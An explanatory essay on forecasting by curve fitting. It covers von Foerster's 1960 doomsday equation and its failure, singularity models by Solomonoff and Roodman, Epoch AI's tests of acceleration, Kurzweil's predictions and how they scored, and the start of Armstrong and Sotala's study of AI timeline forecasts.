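In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) presented a mechanism, data and a margin of error. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The paper, published in *Science*, began with the usual models of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth. For example, fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so the population's growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off.

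Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population may then be better at protecting and feeding itself, so its growth rate may rise with its size. In symbols:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

Here N is the number of people, t is the date, and a and k are constants. The growth rate, which is the yearly increase divided by N, is aN^k. Growth is exponential if k is 0, as in the technology trends of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and hyperbolic if k is 1.

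It is easy to see why this equation reaches infinity when k is 1, because 1/N then falls by the same amount every year. If the population starts at 3 billion, 1/N is 1/3, with N in billions. If 1/N falls by 1/180 a year, it is 1/6 after 30 years, which means 6 billion people, and 1/12 after 45 years, which means 12 billion. After 60 years it is zero, and N is infinite.

Any value of k above zero makes the population infinite at a finite date. The time remaining is 1 divided by the product of k and the current growth rate. With k at 1 and a population growing by 1.5% a year, that is 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Someone who accepts the equation and knows k can therefore work out the date from today's growth rate alone.

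To find the constants, von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed merely to repeat another. They then chose the values that made the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The result was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The exponent corresponds to a k of about 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, which is close for data covering a hundred generations. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the same method with evidence from his own time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

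The fitted date was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, which gives a range from 2021 to 2032. The decimal corresponds to mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, a Friday in 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke.

It is harder to say how much else was a joke. In 1960, Time magazine reported the forecast as the work of an earnest scholar. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers, and his *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes von Foerster as a former magician who never broke character. An early draft of the article said humanity would choke to death, which von Foerster and his colleagues changed to "squeezed to death". He defended the article against critical letters and then never wrote about population again. *Prediction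 misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that he never believed in the date and expected something to regulate the population before then.

The text of the 1960 paper supports that reading. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and von Foerster and his co-authors hoped this growth would not continue. To stop it, the last part of the paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family.

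### The formula against the record

The table compares the 1960 formula with rounded United Nations population estimates. The last two columns give average yearly growth since the row above.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth in the formula | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
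| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 7.0% | 1.2% |

For more than thirty years, the formula underestimated the world's population. In 1975 there were about 13% more people than it predicted, so doomsday seemed to be coming early. The mathematician Brad Willms made this point in his 2010 talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, saying that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday date. The prediction overtook the actual population at about that time. It was roughly a tenth too high by 2000 and more than three times the actual population by 2020.

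The growth columns show that the equation began to fail much earlier. Its central claim is that growth speeds up as population rises, but Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s. The real population was ahead of the formula by then, and the slowdown took about two decades to erase that lead. In 1990 the totals alone still made the equation look accurate, with 5.3 billion people against a predicted 5.0 billion, although its central claim had been false for twenty years.

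The slowdown also means that a forecaster who kept refitting the equation would have seen the predicted date move further away. If the equation were restarted with the average growth rate of 2000 to 2020, the population would become infinite in about 80 years, compared with 67 years when the forecast was made in 1960.

### Why the curve broke

Cohen's explanation in Gibbs is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation depends on a loop in which more people make more discoveries, discoveries raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last link held for most of history, because extra food mostly led to more people. It failed in one country after another during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, as families became richer and had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Shendruk reports that the global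 birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, which is about the reduction the "peoplo-stat" was meant to achieve.

Population growth would have fallen behind the curve even if people had wanted large families. For 2020, the formula requires the population to grow by 14% a year. Even if nobody died, that would take one birth a year for every seven people. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so more than half of them would have to give birth every year.

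A small model shows how much depends on that last link. Let A be the level of technology and N the number of people who might improve it, and suppose that technology advances at the rate

dA/dt = cNA^φ

where c is a constant and φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is 1, a given number of people raise technology by the same percentage each year, however advanced it already is. If φ is lower, the same people achieve smaller percentage gains as technology advances, because the easier discoveries are behind them.

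Suppose that better technology supports proportionally more people, so that N rises in step with A. The equation becomes dA/dt = cA^(1+φ), with c rescaled, which is von Foerster's equation with φ in place of k. A then reaches infinity in finite time whenever φ is above zero. If N instead stays constant, there is no singularity when φ is 1 or lower, because growth is exponential when φ is 1 and slower when φ is below 1. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses similar reasoning to explain why growth in world output accelerated over 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

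The blogger Scott Alexander also concluded that AI could return growth to its old hyperbolic path. Industrial economies still turn output into machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but cannot invent anything. AI might be able to invent things, and if money can buy computers that do research, and the research produces more money, then output once again leads to more researchers. The AI would not have to be much more intelligent than people, provided there could be a great deal of it. Software is also much quicker to copy than people are to raise, so the biological limit on population growth would not apply.

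The suggestion is sound, but it shows only that the infinity is possible. AI would have to do nearly all of the research, or the work left to humans would limit the pace. The supply of chips and electricity would have to keep up with investment. And φ would have to be above zero for AI research. If it is below zero, discoveries get harder so quickly that growth slows down even when every gain goes into more researchers. Two thousand years of population estimates cannot establish φ for AI research, because they reflect farmers and craftsmen improving agriculture. Evidence would have to come from AI research itself, such as the speed-up that the evaluation group METR has tried to measure at Anthropic.

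### Solomonoff's infinity of 1985

Ray Solomonoff put a loop of this kind into equations decades before Alexander described it. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* starts the clock when machines match the capacity of all human computer scientists and cost little enough to buy in bulk. It uses three quantities. The size of the computer science community, human and artificial, is c. The computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both are 1 at the start. Yearly spending on AI is R, and a value of 1 means enough money to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. Two equations connect them:

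dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

By the first, spending adds artificial researchers, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. By the second, a community twice the size improves computers twice as fast. Solomonoff set A to about 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years when only the human community is at work. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

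Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, as in the population equation with k = 1. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years if R = 1, 11.1 years if R = 0.1, and 21.5 years if R = 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop rather than the budget.

To estimate a date, he guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost 10 million dollars in 1985 and would be a thousand times cheaper in 40 years. Ten thousand such machines would then cost 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending 10 million dollars a year from then on corresponds to an R of 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036. AI companies now spend many thousands of times more than that, and in his equations higher spending shortens the wait. But the wait begins only when the machines can do the work of computer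 scientists. He thought this first required a general theory of problem solving, which he expected between 1 and 50 years after 1985.

Solomonoff did not believe that the infinity would occur. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid, and he thought the weak point in his was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. He still expected growth by a factor of at least 100 within those 11 years, which he considered dramatic enough.

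Solomonoff's second equation is also questionable. The number of computer scientists had grown enormously since the 1950s, so if progress were proportional to their number, the doubling time should have been shrinking, but he treated it as a steady four years. If it was steady while the community grew, then each researcher was contributing less and less, and the same might happen with artificial researchers.

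### Two curves that agree until it matters

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the 1960 exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), with better data running from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted one law to two thousand years of data, but Yakovenko finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. Before that, population grew exponentially but extremely slowly at first, and later somewhat faster than exponentially. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, he attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

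The hyperbola since 1700 points to infinity in 2030, close to the old date. In the twenty-first century, however, 1/N has stopped falling in a straight line. Yakovenko therefore replaces the time remaining in the formula, 2030 − t, with

√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

This can never be smaller than 32, so the population never becomes infinite. It peaks in 2030 and then declines.

The extra term makes almost no difference far from 2030. With the other constants unchanged, in 1900 the curve that goes to infinity is 3% higher than the curve that peaks. It is 10% higher in 1960, 46% higher in 2000, and more than three times as high in 2020. The population estimates of 1960 were scattered around their curve by about 7%. Nobody in 1900 could have used the data to choose between a future with infinitely many people and one with a shrinking population, and even in 1960 it would have been difficult.

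A good fit can rule out simpler patterns over the period the data cover. If population had always grown by 1.5% a year, counting back from 3 billion people in 1960 would leave a single person in about the year 500. Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that growth had sped up. But a fit cannot show that the cause of a pattern will continue, and the data are least informative about the terms that determine how the pattern ends. The 1960 formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. Von Foerster's team used it to calculate that the first human being lived about 200 billion years ago, long before astronomers think the universe existed.

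Yakovenko's own forecast may fail for the same reason. World population is still growing by about 70 million a year, so growth would have to stop abruptly for it to peak in 2030. His formula takes its date from the hyperbola and changes only what is predicted to happen then.

### The same question about world output

David Roodman has applied the method to the economy. In his model of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, growth depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks. Because of the shocks, the model gives a range of dates instead of a single one. Using data from 10,000 BCE onwards, Roodman (2026) finds that an explosion of output to infinity is "all but inevitable", with a median date of 2047.

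The model fits history closely. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the range it predicted, whereas only a fifth would if the predicted ranges were the right width. The observations cluster this tightly partly because Roodman fitted the model to that same history. The model fits the stable growth of recent decades less well, and that is the part of the record nearest to the forecast.

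The phrase "all but inevitable" largely reflects the form of the equation rather than a finding about whether the explosion will happen. A model in which growth speeds up with size, and nothing ever runs out, will reach infinity sooner or later on almost every path. In the abstract of an earlier version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman reports that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources. An explosion can then lead to a collapse. Roodman finds the infinities implausible and concludes more modestly that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

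In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an explosion had begun. For him, the crucial question is how easily information can substitute for ordinary labour, materials and equipment. If it substitutes easily, computing can take over more and more of production as it gets cheaper, and growth keeps accelerating. Otherwise, whatever computers cannot provide holds the economy back, however cheap computing becomes.

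An approaching singularity should therefore show up in economic statistics. Productivity should grow faster and faster, and capital owners' share of income should rise towards 100%. Futurism, reporting on the first version of the paper, counted two of seven such indicators as consistent with an approaching singularity. Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, which summarises the revision's six tests, productivity growth was slowing rather than speeding up, and the singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

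These tests have an advantage over curve fitting because they check the mechanism as well as the total, which can reveal a break decades sooner, as the population record shows. They are weaker as a forecast for the rest of the century. The data predate the spread of large language models, and an industry that makes up 1% of the economy adds only half a percentage point to overall growth even when it expands by 50% a year. Overall growth could therefore look ordinary until shortly before it accelerated.

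### Straight lines and hyperbolas in AI progress

Measurements of AI itself are more direct, though they cover only a few years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, on four measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Another is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The other two are an index of mathematical ability and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

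Epoch AI's method avoids the main weakness of the 1960 paper by testing each curve on data that were not used to fit it. It fits the curve to the earlier data, measures how well the curve predicts the following six months, then adds another data point and repeats the process.

The hyperbola did not come first on any of the measures. On three of them, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The second line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. On WeirdML a single straight line did best, with no acceleration at all. (For time horizons Epoch AI used logarithms, so a straight line there means that the task length itself grows exponentially.)

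AI progress has therefore sped up in mathematics and programming, but this does not mean that it keeps speeding up. A single change of method could have caused one jump and a steeper line, and a straight line never reaches infinity. Epoch AI adds that several of the accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the data are not enough to determine how fast progress is growing. The forecaster in 1900 had the same problem, but with two thousand years of data instead of a few.

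*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) is a deliberate joke, with a countdown timer, but it opens with an argument that people make seriously, that since progress is accelerating, the interesting question is when the singularity will come, not whether. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of five series: scores on a knowledge test called MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each series, he looked for the date at which a curve reaching infinity would best fit the data.

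Four of the five measures had no such date. Their data were close to a straight line, as is a hyperbola with a very distant infinity, so the curve fitted better the later Pedersen set the infinity. Only the count of papers curved towards a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen acknowledges that this count measures the excitement of researchers and not the ability of machines. When a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, he corrected them, but the date did not change because it had never depended on those scores.

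When he combined the five series, he excluded any that did not give a finite date. A series that grows in a straight line is evidence against a singularity, at least on current trends, so excluding it turns the question of whether a singularity will happen into one of when. Four of the five series were straight, and the method still produced a date, as it would have if all five had curved towards infinity.

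## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the record of his predictions

The best-known dates for human-level AI and the singularity, 2029 and 2045, come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Like von Foerster, he extrapolates past growth, but his curves, unlike hyperbolic ones, never reach infinity. He uses "singularity" in the looser sense, to mean change too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow. His dates depend on how much computing power people can buy and how much of it a mind requires.

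### How the law works

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that every technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly while engineers learn to use it, then quickly, and then hardly at all as it nears its limits. By then a different technology is ready to take over and start its own S-curve. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in computing since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits.

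Suppose that each technology makes computing a thousand times cheaper over 20 years and then levels off. Two in a row make it a million times cheaper in 40 years, and three make it a billion times cheaper in 60. The amount of computing a dollar buys grows exponentially over the series, although each technology levels off. But the growth stays exponential only if each successor arrives on time and brings as large a gain as the one before. If the fourth technology came 20 years late, or made computing only ten times cheaper, growth would fall behind the exponential.

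Kurzweil gives two reasons to expect successors to keep coming. Engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones, and as computing gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on it. He puts both into a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount that people spend on computing. He assumes that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to W, and that new knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing power people pay for. With a constant c, this gives

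dW/dt = cNW

If spending stays constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, then so does the growth rate, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. (His own solution contains a mistake in the algebra. The formula he ends with makes the growth rate rise in a straight line.)

Kurzweil used the prices and speeds of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century to show that computing power per dollar had grown double exponentially. It doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

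Kurzweil applied the law to all of technology, and even to biological evolution. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He appears to have counted each decade at the rate reached at its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000. The larger problem is that overall progress, unlike computing power per dollar, has no unit of measurement.

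The law has done fairly well on that measure. Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months. Doubling every year would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 260,000, and under the formula Kurzweil fitted to his data in 2001, the doubling time would have fallen to about 11 months by 2023. Growth has therefore remained exponential, but it has slowed down rather than accelerating as he expected.

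Kurzweil has also tried to explain why the trend should be so regular. In an interview about his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is very predictable. The comparison is weak because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently, whereas only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. Those companies share suppliers, so a single war or technical failure could disrupt the whole trend.

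### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023. In 2005 he used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶ and gave the year as 2020. He expected both hardware and software to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine.

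The brain estimate is very uncertain, but Kurzweil points out that this hardly matters when growth is exponential. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

The calculation for 2045 uses the computing power of all humanity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

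1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ each, also perform about 10²⁶.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then have a billion times the power of all human brains.

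Kurzweil thought that machines matching the computing capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s would not yet change human life deeply enough to count as a singularity, but that a billion times that capacity would. As AI Impacts observes, he doesn't explain why the larger figure is needed. If he had chosen a million times instead, his date for the singularity would have been ten doublings earlier.

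The fifth step also requires much faster growth than has ever been seen. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 13 years takes a doubling every five months. Elsewhere Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030, and starting from there, a doubling every eight months would be enough. At the actual pace of 16 months, computing would reach 10²⁶ in the 2060s or 2070s, even if the previous milestone came on time. Spending ten times as much would bring the date forward by only four or five years.

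Kurzweil still expects the singularity in 2045, but he has changed what he expects to happen then. In 2005 he said the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In the 2024 book, people connect their brains to computers and extend their minds "many millions-fold". Even if everybody on Earth did this, their combined intelligence would be far below the 2005 figure.

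### From hardware to intelligence

The price of computing does not show that a machine with as much computing power as a brain will be intelligent. Kurzweil agrees, calling the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, about when he expected a supercomputer to do so, but it had no general intelligence.

The trend also gives a different date for each budget. Kurzweil forecast that as much computing power as a human brain has would be available in a supercomputer by 2010, for $1,000 in the early 2020s, and for one cent in 2037. To get a date for human-level AI from these figures, he needed to know which budget matters and how long the software would take to write.

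His argument about software relied mainly on studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and he expected researchers to turn the scans into working models almost as quickly. He predicted that they would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and that engineers could then use the brain's methods in machines. AI Impacts notes that this argument makes software progress sound fast but gives no measure of it in years, so it can't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

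Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, attacked this part of the forecast in a 2011 article written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways Allen thought people could get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. He thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require scientific progress to accelerate massively. Allen and Greaves expected it to slow instead because of what they called the "complexity brake". As quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

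Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design can't be more complicated than the genetic instructions for building it. That limits how long a description of the design has to be, but researchers may still need a very long time to find and understand that description. Biologists have had nearly all of the human genome since 2003, and they still can't use it to explain how the brain works.

Allen and Greaves have been right about the brain so far, since nobody has a working model of the whole human brain. But this mattered less than either side expected, because AI developers succeeded without first understanding how people think, by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil had suggested something similar in 2001, when he wrote that computers would learn to read by the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's books and magazines.

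Because such networks improve with more computing power, this route also made hardware more important than his critics had allowed. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told him in 1964 that networks with many layers could handle great complexity. These networks became practical only in the 2010s, after computing power per dollar had risen by a factor of more than a billion. This is good evidence that a shortage of hardware held AI back for decades. But it concerns only one method, and nobody could have inferred it from the price of computing in 1999 or 2005.

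### Modis and the search for a ceiling

Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken part of an S-curve for an exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he describes S-curve growth as proportional at any moment to both the growth already achieved and the growth that remains. Early on, so much growth remains that using some of it up makes no visible difference, and the S-curve looks exponential. Modis thinks people can first tell the two apart when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling and the corresponding exponential is 15% higher. The ceiling is then only about seven times the current level.

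This works only once growth has begun to slow, because earlier data fit any ceiling that is high enough. To get around this, Modis assumes that nothing can seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size. He supports this assumption with the examples of American oil production, transistors per chip, and world population. From them he concludes that any trend that already matters to society has at most about another 14-fold increase ahead of it.

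If computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months after 2012, as it did on average from 2005, it had risen about 300-fold by 2023.

Kurzweil accepts that single technologies level off, but he expects new ones to replace them. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves forms part of a larger S-curve, which levels off as well. He may be right, but the argument doesn't show where the larger ceiling is. His own work on population shows how uncertain such estimates are. An S-curve fitted to the years since 1900 is already flattening, while one fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion people in about 2700.

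Modis tried the method on internet use, with poor results. *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005) announced that the boom years were over and that significant growth outside the United States and Europe was a couple of decades away. In 2012 he put the ceiling on use at 72% of the population in the United States and little more than 67% in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected use to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years.

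*Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the share of people online worldwide at 74%. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union is online, so are about 70% of all other people, more than twice Modis's ceiling of 33%. The ITU figure is from three years after his ten-year forecast period ended, but the number of users worldwide grew by only about 3% in each of the last two years, so the share must also have been far above 33% in 2022. Modis had allowed for a new period of growth, but only after a slow decade, which did not happen.

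Modis's choice of an S-curve for internet use was reasonable, because use can't exceed 100% of the population, but he got the ceiling badly wrong. Kurzweil's idea of successive technologies better describes what happened, because smartphones brought many people online who had never owned a computer.

Modis has a stronger objection to Kurzweil's claims about progress in general. One of the main graphs in Kurzweil's 2005 book uses Modis's milestones from the history of the universe, such as the origin of life, the invention of agriculture and the spread of the internet. Modis had combined 302 dates from several lists into 28 milestones. He assumed they were all equally important, so a shorter gap between two milestones meant faster change.

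The milestones come closer and closer together, and Modis fitted two curves to them. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with the gaps shrinking so quickly that infinitely many would occur by about 2023. The S-curve puts the next ones in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The exponential version has clearly failed, but the data are too poor for that to confirm the S-curve. Modis admits that one of the lists was his own guesswork and that another came from a biology professor's class assignment. He adds that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could by itself make the milestones seem to crowd together.

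### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured something closer to Kurzweil's feedback loop in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology by the research effort that went into it, and called the result research productivity. Across the American economy, it has halved about every 13 years. Chip makers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

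Kurzweil's equation has no such diminishing returns. It implies that 18 times the resources would make progress 18 times as fast, so the number of transistors should have ended up doubling every six weeks.

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that research effort grew enough to make up for the difference, and that his law already includes growing resources. That explains why the trend has lasted. But research effort that doubles every 13 years grows about 200-fold in a century. There will not be enough people to supply it, so for the trend to continue, machines would at some point have to do most of the research.

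The same figures suggest that growth would speed up if better chips could supply all the additional researchers. Kurzweil's assumption amounts to setting φ at 1 in the growth equation from the discussion of von Foerster, dA/dt = cNA^φ. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. For growth to stay steady under those conditions, φ has to be about 0.8. This means that new ideas for chips did get harder to find, but slowly enough to allow the speedup.

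In the wider economy, by contrast, technology improved by only about a quarter each time research effort doubled, which puts φ at about −2. With φ below zero, growth would slow even if machines did all the research. Bloom and his colleagues therefore give Kurzweil's critics good evidence of diminishing returns, but their figures for chips are still consistent with an intelligence explosion.

### How his predictions scored

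In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made many specific predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, recruited volunteers to check them. Armstrong (2013) reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* that nine volunteers rated the 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Only one volunteer rated the whole list. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, made a separate assessment.

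Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 predictions. Of the 46 volunteers, 34 returned ratings, and 24 rated every prediction. He asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019, so predictions about remote meetings and teaching got no credit for changes the pandemic brought.

| Who judged | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
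| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Second group | 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

Kurzweil scores himself far higher. He has counted 102 of 108 predictions (94%) as correct, and 127 of 147 (86%) in a longer list. The second figure has become part of his reputation, and Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* cites it as evidence of his track record.

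Part of the gap comes from the wording of the predictions. One reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil called a product "common" if it was on sale, however few people owned one. The score also depends on how an assessor divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appeared as two predictions in Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. An assessor who required the whole statement to be right would have counted one failure.

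These percentages also don't reflect how difficult the predictions were. The volunteers' highest-rated prediction for 2019 was that there would still be a human underclass. The next, which was much less obvious in 1999, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political issue because databases would record almost everything they did. Nobody collected matching predictions from other people in 1999, so we can't compare Kurzweil's record with theirs. Armstrong thought that even 30% was well above chance for such specific claims, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also uses the 1999 predictions as a case study.

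His accuracy fell as he looked further ahead, from 42% after ten years to 24% after twenty. The volunteers all judged five of the predictions for 2019 false, mostly ones about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Another reader, who had graded earlier predictions himself, thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks all arrived, some of them just before the deadline. This is one reader's impression, but it is relevant to Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, which is largely about software.

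### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil still expects to be right about 2029, according to a Hungarian news story from September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. That year also falls within Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030.

Whether a machine has passed the Turing test depends largely on the rules. Language models have already passed short versions, in which people talk to them for a few minutes. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a much harder version, with two-hour interviews, by 2029. He has pointed out that a machine would have to hide its abilities to pass any such test, because the judges would recognize it as a machine if it solved every mathematical problem instantly. A system could therefore be better than people at most intellectual work and still fail the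 test because its developers had no interest in making it imitate a person.

Kurzweil's broader forecast that AI will match human intelligence looks much more plausible than it did when he made it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that, barring a deliberate slowdown, Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. This AI would meet a higher standard than Kurzweil's, so if they are roughly right, his date may be slightly late.

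Others still think it is far too early. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005 and republished the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Quiggin is talking about superhuman AI, so he and Kurzweil could both be right if getting from human-level AI to something far better took many years.

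If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a date that many critics considered far too early. His method will deserve less credit, because computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than he expected and nobody has reverse-engineered the brain. AI companies made up for the slower fall in prices by spending far more money. A company that spends a billion dollars on computing gets a million times what $1,000 would buy, so human-level AI never had to wait for the year in which $1,000 buys as much computing power as a brain has.

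## The Armstrong and Sotala study of 95 predictions

Kurzweil's record is one person's, and researchers need forecasts by many people to judge whether dates for human-level AI are generally trustworthy. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a collection of forecasts going back to 1950. Their most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, was based on a misread spreadsheet column, an error discovered four years later.

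### From 257 statements to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter built the collection for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI, which Armstrong and Sotala sorted into four types. Timelines give a date for a milestone. Scenarios describe what would follow from some event, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI were cheap to copy. Plans are claims that a particular project would succeed if someone carried it out. The last type covers general claims about the field, including arguments that AI is impossible.

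Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave timelines. These 95 exclude anyone who thought AI would never arrive, as would a survey that asked only for a year.

Armstrong and Sotala also sorted predictions by method. Some forecasters used causal models, which derive a result from known causes, or non-causal models, which extend a trend without explaining it. Others took the "outside view", which treats AI as one more case of a familiar pattern. The rest relied on philosophical arguments, or simply on the authority of an expert or a non-expert.

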